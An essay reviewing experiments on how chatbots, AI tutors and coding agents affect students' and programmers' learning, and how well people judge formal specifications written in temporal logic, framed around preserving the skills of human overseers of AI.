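A computer algebra system can solve an equation, but the student has to write the equation first. A chatbot needs only the text of the problem, so it can also write the equation, which is the step that most resembles specification. Several research groups have tested what students can do alone after practising with a chatbot.

### Hints and answers in Turkish classrooms

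*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

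The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. Students in the first group practised with their textbooks and notes. Students in the second also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which had access to the problem they were working on and followed their instructions. Students in the third had a tutor that used the same model with a much longer prompt. The prompt contained instructions to ask what the student had tried, give hints gradually, and never reveal the full solution. It also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

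One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The ordinary chatbot would typically solve the problem and give the equation, which would be 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 if it made no mistakes. The tutor would start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

Bastani and colleagues' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores of the students without AI and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Adding the effects to those averages gives the following scores.

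| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam drop was 5.4 percentage points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is a modest effect, but the practice sessions were supposed to help.

Students most likely copied the chatbot's answers without working through them, since the message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that its errors of logic, by far the most common kind, taught students wrong methods. Students did not do especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones where it usually made those errors.

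The tutor prevented nearly all of the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had only books and notes. The estimate makes a gain of more than about two percentage points unlikely. This is disappointing because students sent the tutor more messages, asked it for answers less often, and more than doubled their practice scores. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and had the correct solution to work from. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, although the evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

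The students were poor judges of what they had learned. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had done worse than the others, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better. An overseer's sense of whether she is keeping her skills may be just as unreliable.

Students took the exam straight after practising, and there was no test at the start of each session. The result therefore shows that students with the ordinary chatbot learned less from practising than students without AI, which is a small-scale example of never-skilling rather than deskilling.

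### Removing the chatbot partway through

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, on skills that most of them had learned at school. They ran three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Their chatbot, GPT-5, had the solution to each fraction problem, so wrong answers were less of a problem than they had been in Turkey.

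In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half of them had the chatbot beside the problem and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. The instructions had said that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but people got no warning just before it disappeared. They could skip any problem, and neither skips nor mistakes affected their pay.

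| Test without AI | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who couldn't do fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Together with an attention check, this removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot, which could solve the problems for them. The chatbot group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

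In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The second experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect on fractions.

The third experiment used reading questions. Each presented two short texts and usually asked how the author of one would respond to the other. People answered five questions with or without the chatbot, then three more without it. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the last three correctly, compared with 89% for the others. The difference is about 0.4 questions per person, though it is unlikely to be due to chance.

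After the second experiment, 61% of the people who'd had the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so this doesn't show that asking for hints is safe. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, although both had done the practice problems alone. Since AI can't explain that gap, the people who ignored the chatbot were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of those who asked for hints.

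### Lost skill, lost motivation or contrast

Skill loss is the least likely explanation for these drops. People lose almost none of a skill after a day of not using it at all, according to the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, and these participants had used the chatbot for only a few minutes.

They had missed some practice, however. The first test problem in both fraction experiments, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem, and the second test problem contained the same sum. Someone who had worked out a few minutes earlier that 2/3 + 1/4 is 11/12 had an advantage over someone who had copied the final answer. Missed practice probably explains less of the reading result. Answering five questions makes the format familiar but is unlikely to make an adult a much better reader.

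Motivation probably played a part too. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in the reading test people's skip rate was 7 percentage points higher after using AI. Even if they would have answered all the additional skipped problems correctly, skipping would explain only about half of the 13-point gap. The rest came from wrong answers, which people also give more often when they try less hard.

A third possibility is a contrast effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, people expect problems to take seconds, so ordinary effort feels like more work than before. In the second and third experiments, they gave the control group a panel of worked examples or reading tips and then took that away too. This rules out the change in the screen's appearance as an explanation, but the control group still didn't experience losing a tool that had been giving them answers.

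Nobody has yet run the experiments that would separate these explanations. Paying people for each correct answer should shrink a gap due to motivation. If researchers tested people the next morning, a contrast effect should have faded, but most of the effect of missed practice would remain. They could also give people a few unaided warm-up problems before the test.

An overseer who reviews nine specifications with AI and then has to review the tenth alone might give up on it too early, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal to anyone measuring whether she has lost her skill over the past year, because a test given minutes after she has worked with AI could make her look less skilled than she is.

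### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform provided a prewritten hint or a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM. The researchers then checked whether the student could answer the first question on the next topic before receiving any help with it.

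Students succeeded 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM, 60.7% after help from a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. LearnLM's lead over human tutors could be due to chance, but its lead over written hints almost certainly isn't. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and edited or rewrote about a quarter of them, most often because it kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. The result therefore applies to AI under close supervision, and it comes from a team that includes the model's developer.

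An older study, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found gains of 17% among people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT, compared with about 2% among those who received none.

An AI tutor can also raise homework scores without raising exam scores. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a course on mathematical proof, the subject in these studies closest to formal specification. Students with an AI tutor averaged 99.6% on two homework assignments, compared with 96.6% for classmates who didn't have it yet. The two groups' midterm scores were not significantly different.

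Two larger trials suggest that the exercises around the chatbot matter as much as the chatbot. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school students to practise mathematics on a teaching platform with or without AI support. After a mistake, students with AI needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer, but they spent longer on the questions where they received support and got through fewer questions overall. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from students who had AI and also had to show mastery of a skill before moving on, but their gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised.

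*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei who took a five-month programming course. All of them had a chatbot that avoided giving answers until they had made an effort. For half of the students, an algorithm also chose the difficulty of each practice problem, using their conversations with the chatbot and their attempts at earlier problems to estimate what they knew. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on a written exam taken without AI. Since every student had the chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

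### Tests weeks later

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to research a topic in artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or without any AI, and gave them two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk. Forty-five days later, 85 of them took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the other group got 68.5%.

The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the work, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for this reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5. Whether to adjust depends on the question, because saving time is one of the main reasons people use ChatGPT. The adjusted gap leaves out any learning students lost by spending less time.

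This study is weaker evidence about forgetting than it seems. Barcaui draws a steeper forgetting curve for the ChatGPT group, but did not test students straight after the talks and assumed that both groups began with perfect knowledge. Each student had researched only one topic, but the test covered all of them, so many questions were about material that students had met only in classmates' talks, if at all. It is odd that the way students studied one topic made so much difference to their results on the whole test.

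Other evidence suggests that people who use AI learn less in the first place, rather than forgetting faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the gap between students with and without AI was the same size at the end of the session and 48 hours later. An early advantage can also disappear. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), people who used ChatGPT or Google for simple learning tasks did better at first than people who used an electronic textbook, but three weeks later the two groups did about the same.

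Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same pattern outside experiments, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but they can't easily do that with a problem that requires manipulating a graph on screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Response times on supervised placement tests didn't change in this way, so students hadn't simply become faster at word problems.

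The supervised tests included some questions at random to check what students had retained. On these questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60% right, they would now get about 53%. The confidence interval is wide, ranging from a tiny fall to one of about 14 percentage points. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because many students were using AI.

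Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see which students used AI, so this is less direct evidence than a randomised trial. But it is hard to think of a change in the curriculum or in the student body that would make students worse at word problems when supervised and better when unsupervised.

### Which kinds of use do harm

Students learned less when they could get the answer before doing any work, and the clearest successes came from help given after they had tried. A chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues tested part of this difference. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that 216 chess club members with at least a year's training practised at home for 12 weeks. According to the *Research platform overview* on Poulidis's website, everyone received the same automatic tips, but one group could also ask for help that revealed the solution. Knowledge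 at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that this group improved by 30% and the group with only automatic tips by 64%.

These players had more help available but learned less than half as much. They knew they were relying on the help too heavily, according to INSEAD Knowledge, yet used it more as the weeks went by. Warning people about overreliance may therefore do little good while the answer is one click away.

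Making AI help slightly harder to get might do more to preserve students' skills. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, found that heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people in a reasoning task, while light users did about as well as those who used none. People who struggle have more reason to ask for help, so neither result proves that asking caused the poor performance.

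Results also depend on what the AI replaces. The Turkish students without AI were working through problems with their notes, which is a good way to learn, and even a well-designed tutor didn't improve on it. In the British trial, the alternative to a conversation was a single written hint. AI is more likely to help someone who would otherwise be stuck than someone who would solve the problem alone. A new reviewer who can't make sense of a formal specification may learn a lot from asking a chatbot what a clause means. An experienced reviewer who could find the fault in ten minutes would probably get better practice by looking for it herself.

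### From students to experts

Most of these studies concern people learning something for the first time. The Turkish result is a reason to worry about how new overseers will be trained, but it provides almost no evidence on whether someone with 20 years' experience will lose her skills. The chess players are a closer match, since they already had some skill and used the AI for three months. Even the group that could get solutions on demand got better, so the experiment shows slower improvement rather than decline. It also had no group without AI.

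Liu and colleagues' participants could already do fractions and read, and they did worse after using AI for a short time. If the cause was lower effort, experts could be affected too, because people can know how to do something and still lack the patience to do it. But experts usually care more about their work than people earning about $3 for an online study, and they have more to lose by giving up.

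School problems are also easier to mark than specifications. Each has a known answer, so a teacher can give an AI tutor the solution and tell it not to reveal it. This is impossible for a new specification whose faults are still unknown, but it would work for practice material with seeded errors, which are faults deliberately planted in otherwise sound specifications. For the sorting specification that requires only increasing order, an AI tutor could ask the reviewer what would happen if a program returned an empty list, and let her work out which clause is missing. The Turkish experiment suggests that this would be better practice than having the AI name the clause, but nobody has tested it on specifications.

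## Programmers learning a new library with AI help

Working programmers resemble overseers more than students do, because they have to decide whether an AI's output is fit to use. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much programmers learn about an unfamiliar library when AI helps them use it.

### An hour with Trio

The tool was Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Programmers use it to write asynchronous code, which starts several jobs and switches to another when one has to wait, for example for data.

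Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly and had never used the Trio library. More than half had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers randomly gave 26 of them an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and supply a complete solution on request. The other 26 worked without AI, though everyone could search the web. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One ran a timer alongside other functions, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

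The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen held a fellowship. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. This is a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of people who worked without AI scored above the AI group's average. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

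People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two-minute gap probably understates the time AI saved, because four people without it ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with it finished. But some people spent a total of up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

The quiz had 14 questions on seven ideas in Trio. Some were conceptual, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails. Others asked what a piece of code does, or what is wrong with it. The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading, although the researchers hadn't planned this breakdown. They left out code writing because a programmer can fix syntax mistakes with a quick search. The quiz also didn't ask anyone to write or judge a specification, so its results apply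 to specification skill only if knowledge of concepts and faults carries over to that work.

People took the quiz within minutes of the task, so the result is another small-scale example of never-skilling and doesn't show whether the gap lasts. Some of the gap may come from people trying less hard just after losing the AI, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers who used AI had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, and one wrote, "I feel like I got lazy."

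Unaided performance was hard to measure remotely in the pilot studies. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after stricter warnings, so the researchers moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 people from the AI group into six patterns of use.

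| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
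| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

People chose their own pattern, so this table is a weak basis for advice. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming from another library might need only a couple of conceptual questions, while someone who was lost might keep pasting in error messages. Their quiz scores would then differ even if the AI had taught them equally well. The groups are also tiny. The 86% comes from two people, and with so many ways to divide up 24 people, some groups will differ by chance. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

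To test whether conceptual questions protect learning, researchers would have to randomly assign half the participants to ask only conceptual questions. Bastani and colleagues came closest to this with a tutor that gave hints, and its users did about as well in the exam as students without AI. The seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions also scored about as well as those who had no AI. Both results suggest that careful use of AI avoids the harm to learning but adds little benefit.

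The recordings also show that some people retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer but had much the same quiz scores, so this easy remedy may not work.

### Learning from one's own errors

The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Some errors were typing mistakes that taught little, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer writes "await trio.sleep(1)" to pause a program for a second. If she leaves out "await", Python prepares the pause but never carries it out, so the program continues immediately and Python shows a warning that something was never awaited.

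A programmer who has made this mistake knows that a line can look right and do nothing, and what to look for next time, while one who receives correct code from an AI sees only the working version. Reviewers need to know how programs and specifications go wrong, because a faulty one can look as tidy as a sound one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI became better at debugging by fixing their own errors. This is plausible, but that group also spent more time writing code. Giving the AI group some broken Trio code to repair would help show which mattered.

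Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people find errors in code. Each of the 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java program alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then put errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them without help.

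| | Program written alone | Program written with AI | Program not seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

Five people said that their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look. But people also said they had spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own programs because they remembered the original code, compared with 34% in the programs written with AI. A reviewer who receives a faulty specification from an AI has no correct version to remember, so she is more like someone reading the unseen program. People missed a third of the errors in that program, and 13% of the places they marked as faulty were correct, compared with about 3% in the other programs.

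The chatbot cut average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15. Participants apparently did not use the saved time for more checking, since the recordings showed no obvious increase in it.

Both experiments used chat assistants, but agents edit the code themselves, which leaves people with even less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students as they built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some had an agent, while others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. The agent's users built more accurate websites in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When everyone then had to add features with only the limited chatbot, the agent's users did little better than the others, despite starting from better code.

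The agent's users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting how the website would behave if someone changed a piece of code, which is the closest of the four to a reviewer's work. They may have known less about what was in their program but still been able to reason about a piece of the code when they saw it. Other evidence is also mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, though a study that small could miss a moderate difference.

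### What experienced developers still do

Experienced developers have already made many of these mistakes, so the question for them is how much of the skill they still use. Researchers have watched them work with agents and interviewed them, but these studies show what the developers focus on, not how good their judgement is.

Developers who delegate coding to AI agents put much of their effort into planning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects and analysed 102 Reddit threads. Developers wrote down goals, success criteria and what the agent must not touch, and often had an agent ask about missing details or criticise the plan. Some reported that a good plan let agents run for days without interruption. The plan also served as the agent's instructions, so these developers practised informal specification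 more than they would have by going straight to coding.

A plan still leaves things out. One developer told Park and colleagues that he used the review afterwards to look for "the gap between my intent and the result". He could do this validation by trying out the finished program, but it would be harder to validate a requirement whose violation doesn't show on the screen.

Developers vary widely in how closely they read an AI agent's code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others skimmed the changes, or checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. *Professional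 Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers, likewise found that experienced developers plan and supervise carefully but don't always read the code.

Many of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that if people could guarantee that the tests captured exactly what the product's designers wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. This approach relies entirely on the tests, which act as a partial specification and are often written by an AI too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests from the same AI as the code are not independent evidence, and that someone still has to check that they capture the intent.

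The interviewees trusted the model most in areas they knew least about. One said he usually had to trust it about libraries he had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Shen and Tamkin's experiment imitates this situation, and their result suggests that finishing the job with AI may leave a developer poorly equipped to check the next piece of code in that language.

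In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers working with AI also report reading documentation less, using a debugger less, and less often breaking a large problem into parts before coding. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, deliberately broke work into small pieces so that they could check each one. They were heavy users chosen for their experience with agents, so they may be more methodical than most.

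The following studies don't measure what developers can do without AI. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, followed 800 developers through two years of activity logs and found that AI users wrote much more code and deleted much more, but such logs record what people do with the tool available. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 95 engineers twice, six months apart, and found a modest shift towards checking work, but it relied on their own impressions. A review from July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found only activity data and self-reports on deskilling in software engineering, and there is still no equivalent of the colonoscopy studies. A company could produce one fairly cheaply by having its developers look for seeded errors in a set of programs, without AI, every six months.

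### Do the details still matter?

One could object that Shen and Tamkin measured knowledge nobody will need. If an AI knows Trio better than most programmers, an overseer may have no reason to learn it. Programmers stopped checking machine code once compilers could reliably produce it from a higher-level language, and their programs did not get worse as a result.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software who used agents to build a system for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling, payroll and notes. She decided what the system should do, tried it out, and controlled what went live. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said, so she had the agents recreate failures on purpose to see whether the tests caught them. The researchers compared her checks with 84 items from established security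 guidance and found that the checks already covered 69.

Her worst problems were ones she couldn't see. Some monitors checked that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran didn't lower the score. These checks worked as specified, but the specifications were wrong. An experienced engineer might have anticipated this, though experienced engineers make such mistakes too, and a single case can't show how much training would have helped.

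Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison with compilers also has a weakness. A compiler translates a program that already specifies exactly what to do, but an agent has to fill in what a request leaves open, so someone must notice when it does so incorrectly.

Knowledge from debugging could help programmers notice gaps in a specification. Suppose a specification is "Fetch the record for each of these 100 customers," and one record doesn't exist. The program could stop, skip that customer, or return the other 99 with a warning, and any of these would fit the specification. In Trio, if one task fails and nothing handles the error, the library cancels the tasks running alongside it. A programmer who has watched one missing record cancel dozens of other requests will probably ask what should happen when a record is missing. She can ask the same question when she uses a different library,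 or when she writes a specification without naming one.

So the objection is probably right about the names of commands, which the quiz largely avoided, but weaker about ideas such as how one failure affects other tasks. Debugging a program and judging a specification draw on much of the same knowledge of how programs fail. But someone debugging usually knows what the program should do and has to find out why it doesn't, while a reviewer has to work out whether the specification asks for the right thing.

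A small addition to Shen and Tamkin's experiment would test whether what people learn by programming without AI helps them review specifications. After the programming task, both groups could review several short specifications for fetching records, some sound and some lacking a rule for missing records. If the group that worked without AI found more of the gaps without rejecting more of the sound specifications, overseers would have a reason to keep doing some programming. If the groups did equally well, overseers could more safely leave the details of a library to the AI.

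## How well people judge rules written in temporal logic

The experiments with programmers tested what people knew about code, not whether they could judge a specification. Other researchers have tested that directly, mostly using temporal logic, a family of notations for stating how a system must behave over time. Engineers use it to specify robots, embedded systems and business processes. These experiments show that people don't judge formal specifications very well. Most of the experiments didn't involve AI, so they can't show whether people lose skill by relying on it.

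Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a system's behaviour as a sequence of steps, called a trace. At each step, a basic statement such as "the blue light is on" is either true or false. Four operators specify at which steps such statements must be true.

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G x | Always | x holds now and at every later step |
| F x | Eventually | x holds now or at some later step |
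| X x | Next | x holds at the next step |
| x U y | Until | y holds now or at some later step, and x holds at every step before that |

The symbols ¬, ∧ and ⇒ mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

### Exactly once

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, gives the example "The blue light turns on exactly once". A natural first attempt at formalizing this is F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue), which means that the light is on at some step and off at every later step.

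Suppose the light is on at step 1, off at step 2, on at step 3 and off from then on. The formula accepts this trace because the light is on at step 3 and never comes on again, even though it came on twice. The formula doesn't restrict what happens before the last step when the light is on.

The correct formula is ¬blue U (blue ∧ X G ¬blue), which adds that the light must be off at every step before the one where it comes on. It rejects the trace above because only step 3 satisfies the part in brackets, and the light was already on at step 1.

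Experts make this mistake too. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), asked students and researchers to write a formula for a red light that is on exactly once, and 14 made this error. Apparently four of them were at a research symposium on temporal logic. The 24 participants there each answered only two of the five writing questions, chosen at random, so probably only about ten saw this one.

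The English sentence is also ambiguous. If the light comes on at step 3 and stays on until step 5, most people would say that it turned on once, but the "correct" formula rejects this because it allows the light to be on for only one step. Knowing the logic helps a reviewer notice that the two readings differ, but she has to ask which one is wanted.

### Judging rules for a robot

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could tell if a rule would make a robot do what they wanted. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to LTL. An STL rule can require, for example, that a robot stay more than two metres from a wall for the first 30 seconds.

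The 62 participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who did not move. Participants also saw a rule that limited what the blue team could do. They had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some plan that obeyed it could lose, or no plan could obey it. Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60.

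To see why this is hard, suppose a rule requires a blue robot to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point in the first 30. A robot that starts at home meets the second requirement before it moves, so it can go to the flag and stay there. As with the blue light, each part of the rule is sensible, and the whole sounds like a winning plan, but the rule doesn't say that the robot must return home after reaching the flag.

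On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. Guessing at random among three answers would give about 33%. But half of the rules in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and they did about equally well with all three, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. They preferred the English version but were not significantly more accurate with it. Siu and colleagues also looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

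### A lean towards approval

Participants were right more often than wrong about rules that guaranteed the blue team a win, but wrong more often than right about rules that allowed it to lose. Both differences were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations. This pattern is worse than the reverse for someone whose job is to catch faulty specifications.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. That would explain the pattern, because a rule that permits a winning plan can also permit losing ones. Or people who couldn't work out the answer may have tended to choose "valid". That may be a sensible guess in ordinary work, where most specifications that reach a reviewer may be sound, but the participants had no reason to think most of these rules were.

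Siu and colleagues found a similar lean towards approval when they reanalysed data from an earlier LTL study, in which people judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. People had more trouble recognising mismatches than matches. However, the follow-up STL experiment by Hurley and colleagues, described below, did not find that accuracy depended on whether the rule was sound. The lean is plausible and worrying, but not every study has found it.

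Participants' confidence was little help in spotting their errors. The 49 people who were unfamiliar with formal methods were slightly more confident when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The 13 who were familiar with them scored somewhat better overall, though the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28, where 1 is a perfect relationship. These 13 were very confident whether they were right or wrong. An organisation that asked its experts to recheck only the specifications they felt unsure about would therefore miss many of their mistakes.

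This may reflect less badly on the experts than it seems to. Siu and colleagues point out that people who work with formal methods rarely check by hand whether a specification achieves its purpose. They have had more practice writing rules than looking for ways they fail.

### An attempt at training

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. In a simpler game, a blue robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The 55 participants each judged ten rules, answering yes or no to whether the rule guaranteed a win.

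One group only looked at the rule and answered. The other two groups first had to draw paths for the robot. They needed three winning paths that obeyed the rule to approve it, or one losing path that obeyed the rule to reject it. For one of these two groups, software checked each path and refused any that broke the rule.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
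| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing paths nearly doubled the time people spent, but the differences between the groups' scores were not statistically significant.

The overall accuracy of 65% can't be compared directly with the 45% in the earlier experiment, because people chose between two answers in the later experiment and three in the earlier one. Random guessing would score 50% with two answers and 33% with three. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in 30% of cases in the later experiment and about 18% in the earlier one, a gap of 12 points rather than 20. Even this comparison is too generous to the later group. In the earlier experiment, people who saw that a rule was faulty but gave the wrong reason got no credit, whereas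 in the later one they didn't have to choose between reasons. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up. The games, tutorials and rules differed too, with the later rules containing 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49.

The paths people drew help explain why drawing them made so little difference. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a faulty rule had often drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood what the rule required, but drawing three good paths doesn't show that the rule allows no bad ones. People who correctly rejected a faulty rule were more likely to have drawn a path that broke it, so some of them may have rejected it because they misunderstood it.

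In the exercise, people who were inclined to approve a rule were asked for evidence in its favour. Making everyone first search for a losing path that the rule allows might work better. One participant did this unprompted, by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and asking whether the rule would stop it. This is like looking for the program that does the least while still meeting a sorting specification. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to find such counterexamples, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants would be better at it than experts in logic.

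Participants in Hurley and colleagues' experiment read the rule and then invented behaviour to fit it. Examples might work better if reviewers wrote them before seeing the draft rule, but the experiment did not test this.

### What one session can show

The experiment shows that 20 extra minutes of drawing paths didn't turn beginners into reliable judges, but it is too small to show that the exercise was useless. With only 13 to 15 people left in each group, the advantage of drawing paths with feedback could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to +16 percentage points. The exclusions may also have favoured the group that only judged the rules, because dropping the least engaged people makes a group's results look better. That group lost four of its 17 members for giving up, while the group with feedback lost one of 16.

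The training was limited because participants learned from the feedback whether a path obeyed the rule, but not whether their verdict on the rule was right. Someone who approved one faulty rule could therefore keep approving others for the same reason. Most participants were also new to formal methods, and only seven rated themselves as familiar with them. Hurley and colleagues note that the strongest evidence for this style of teaching comes from courses lasting a semester or more.

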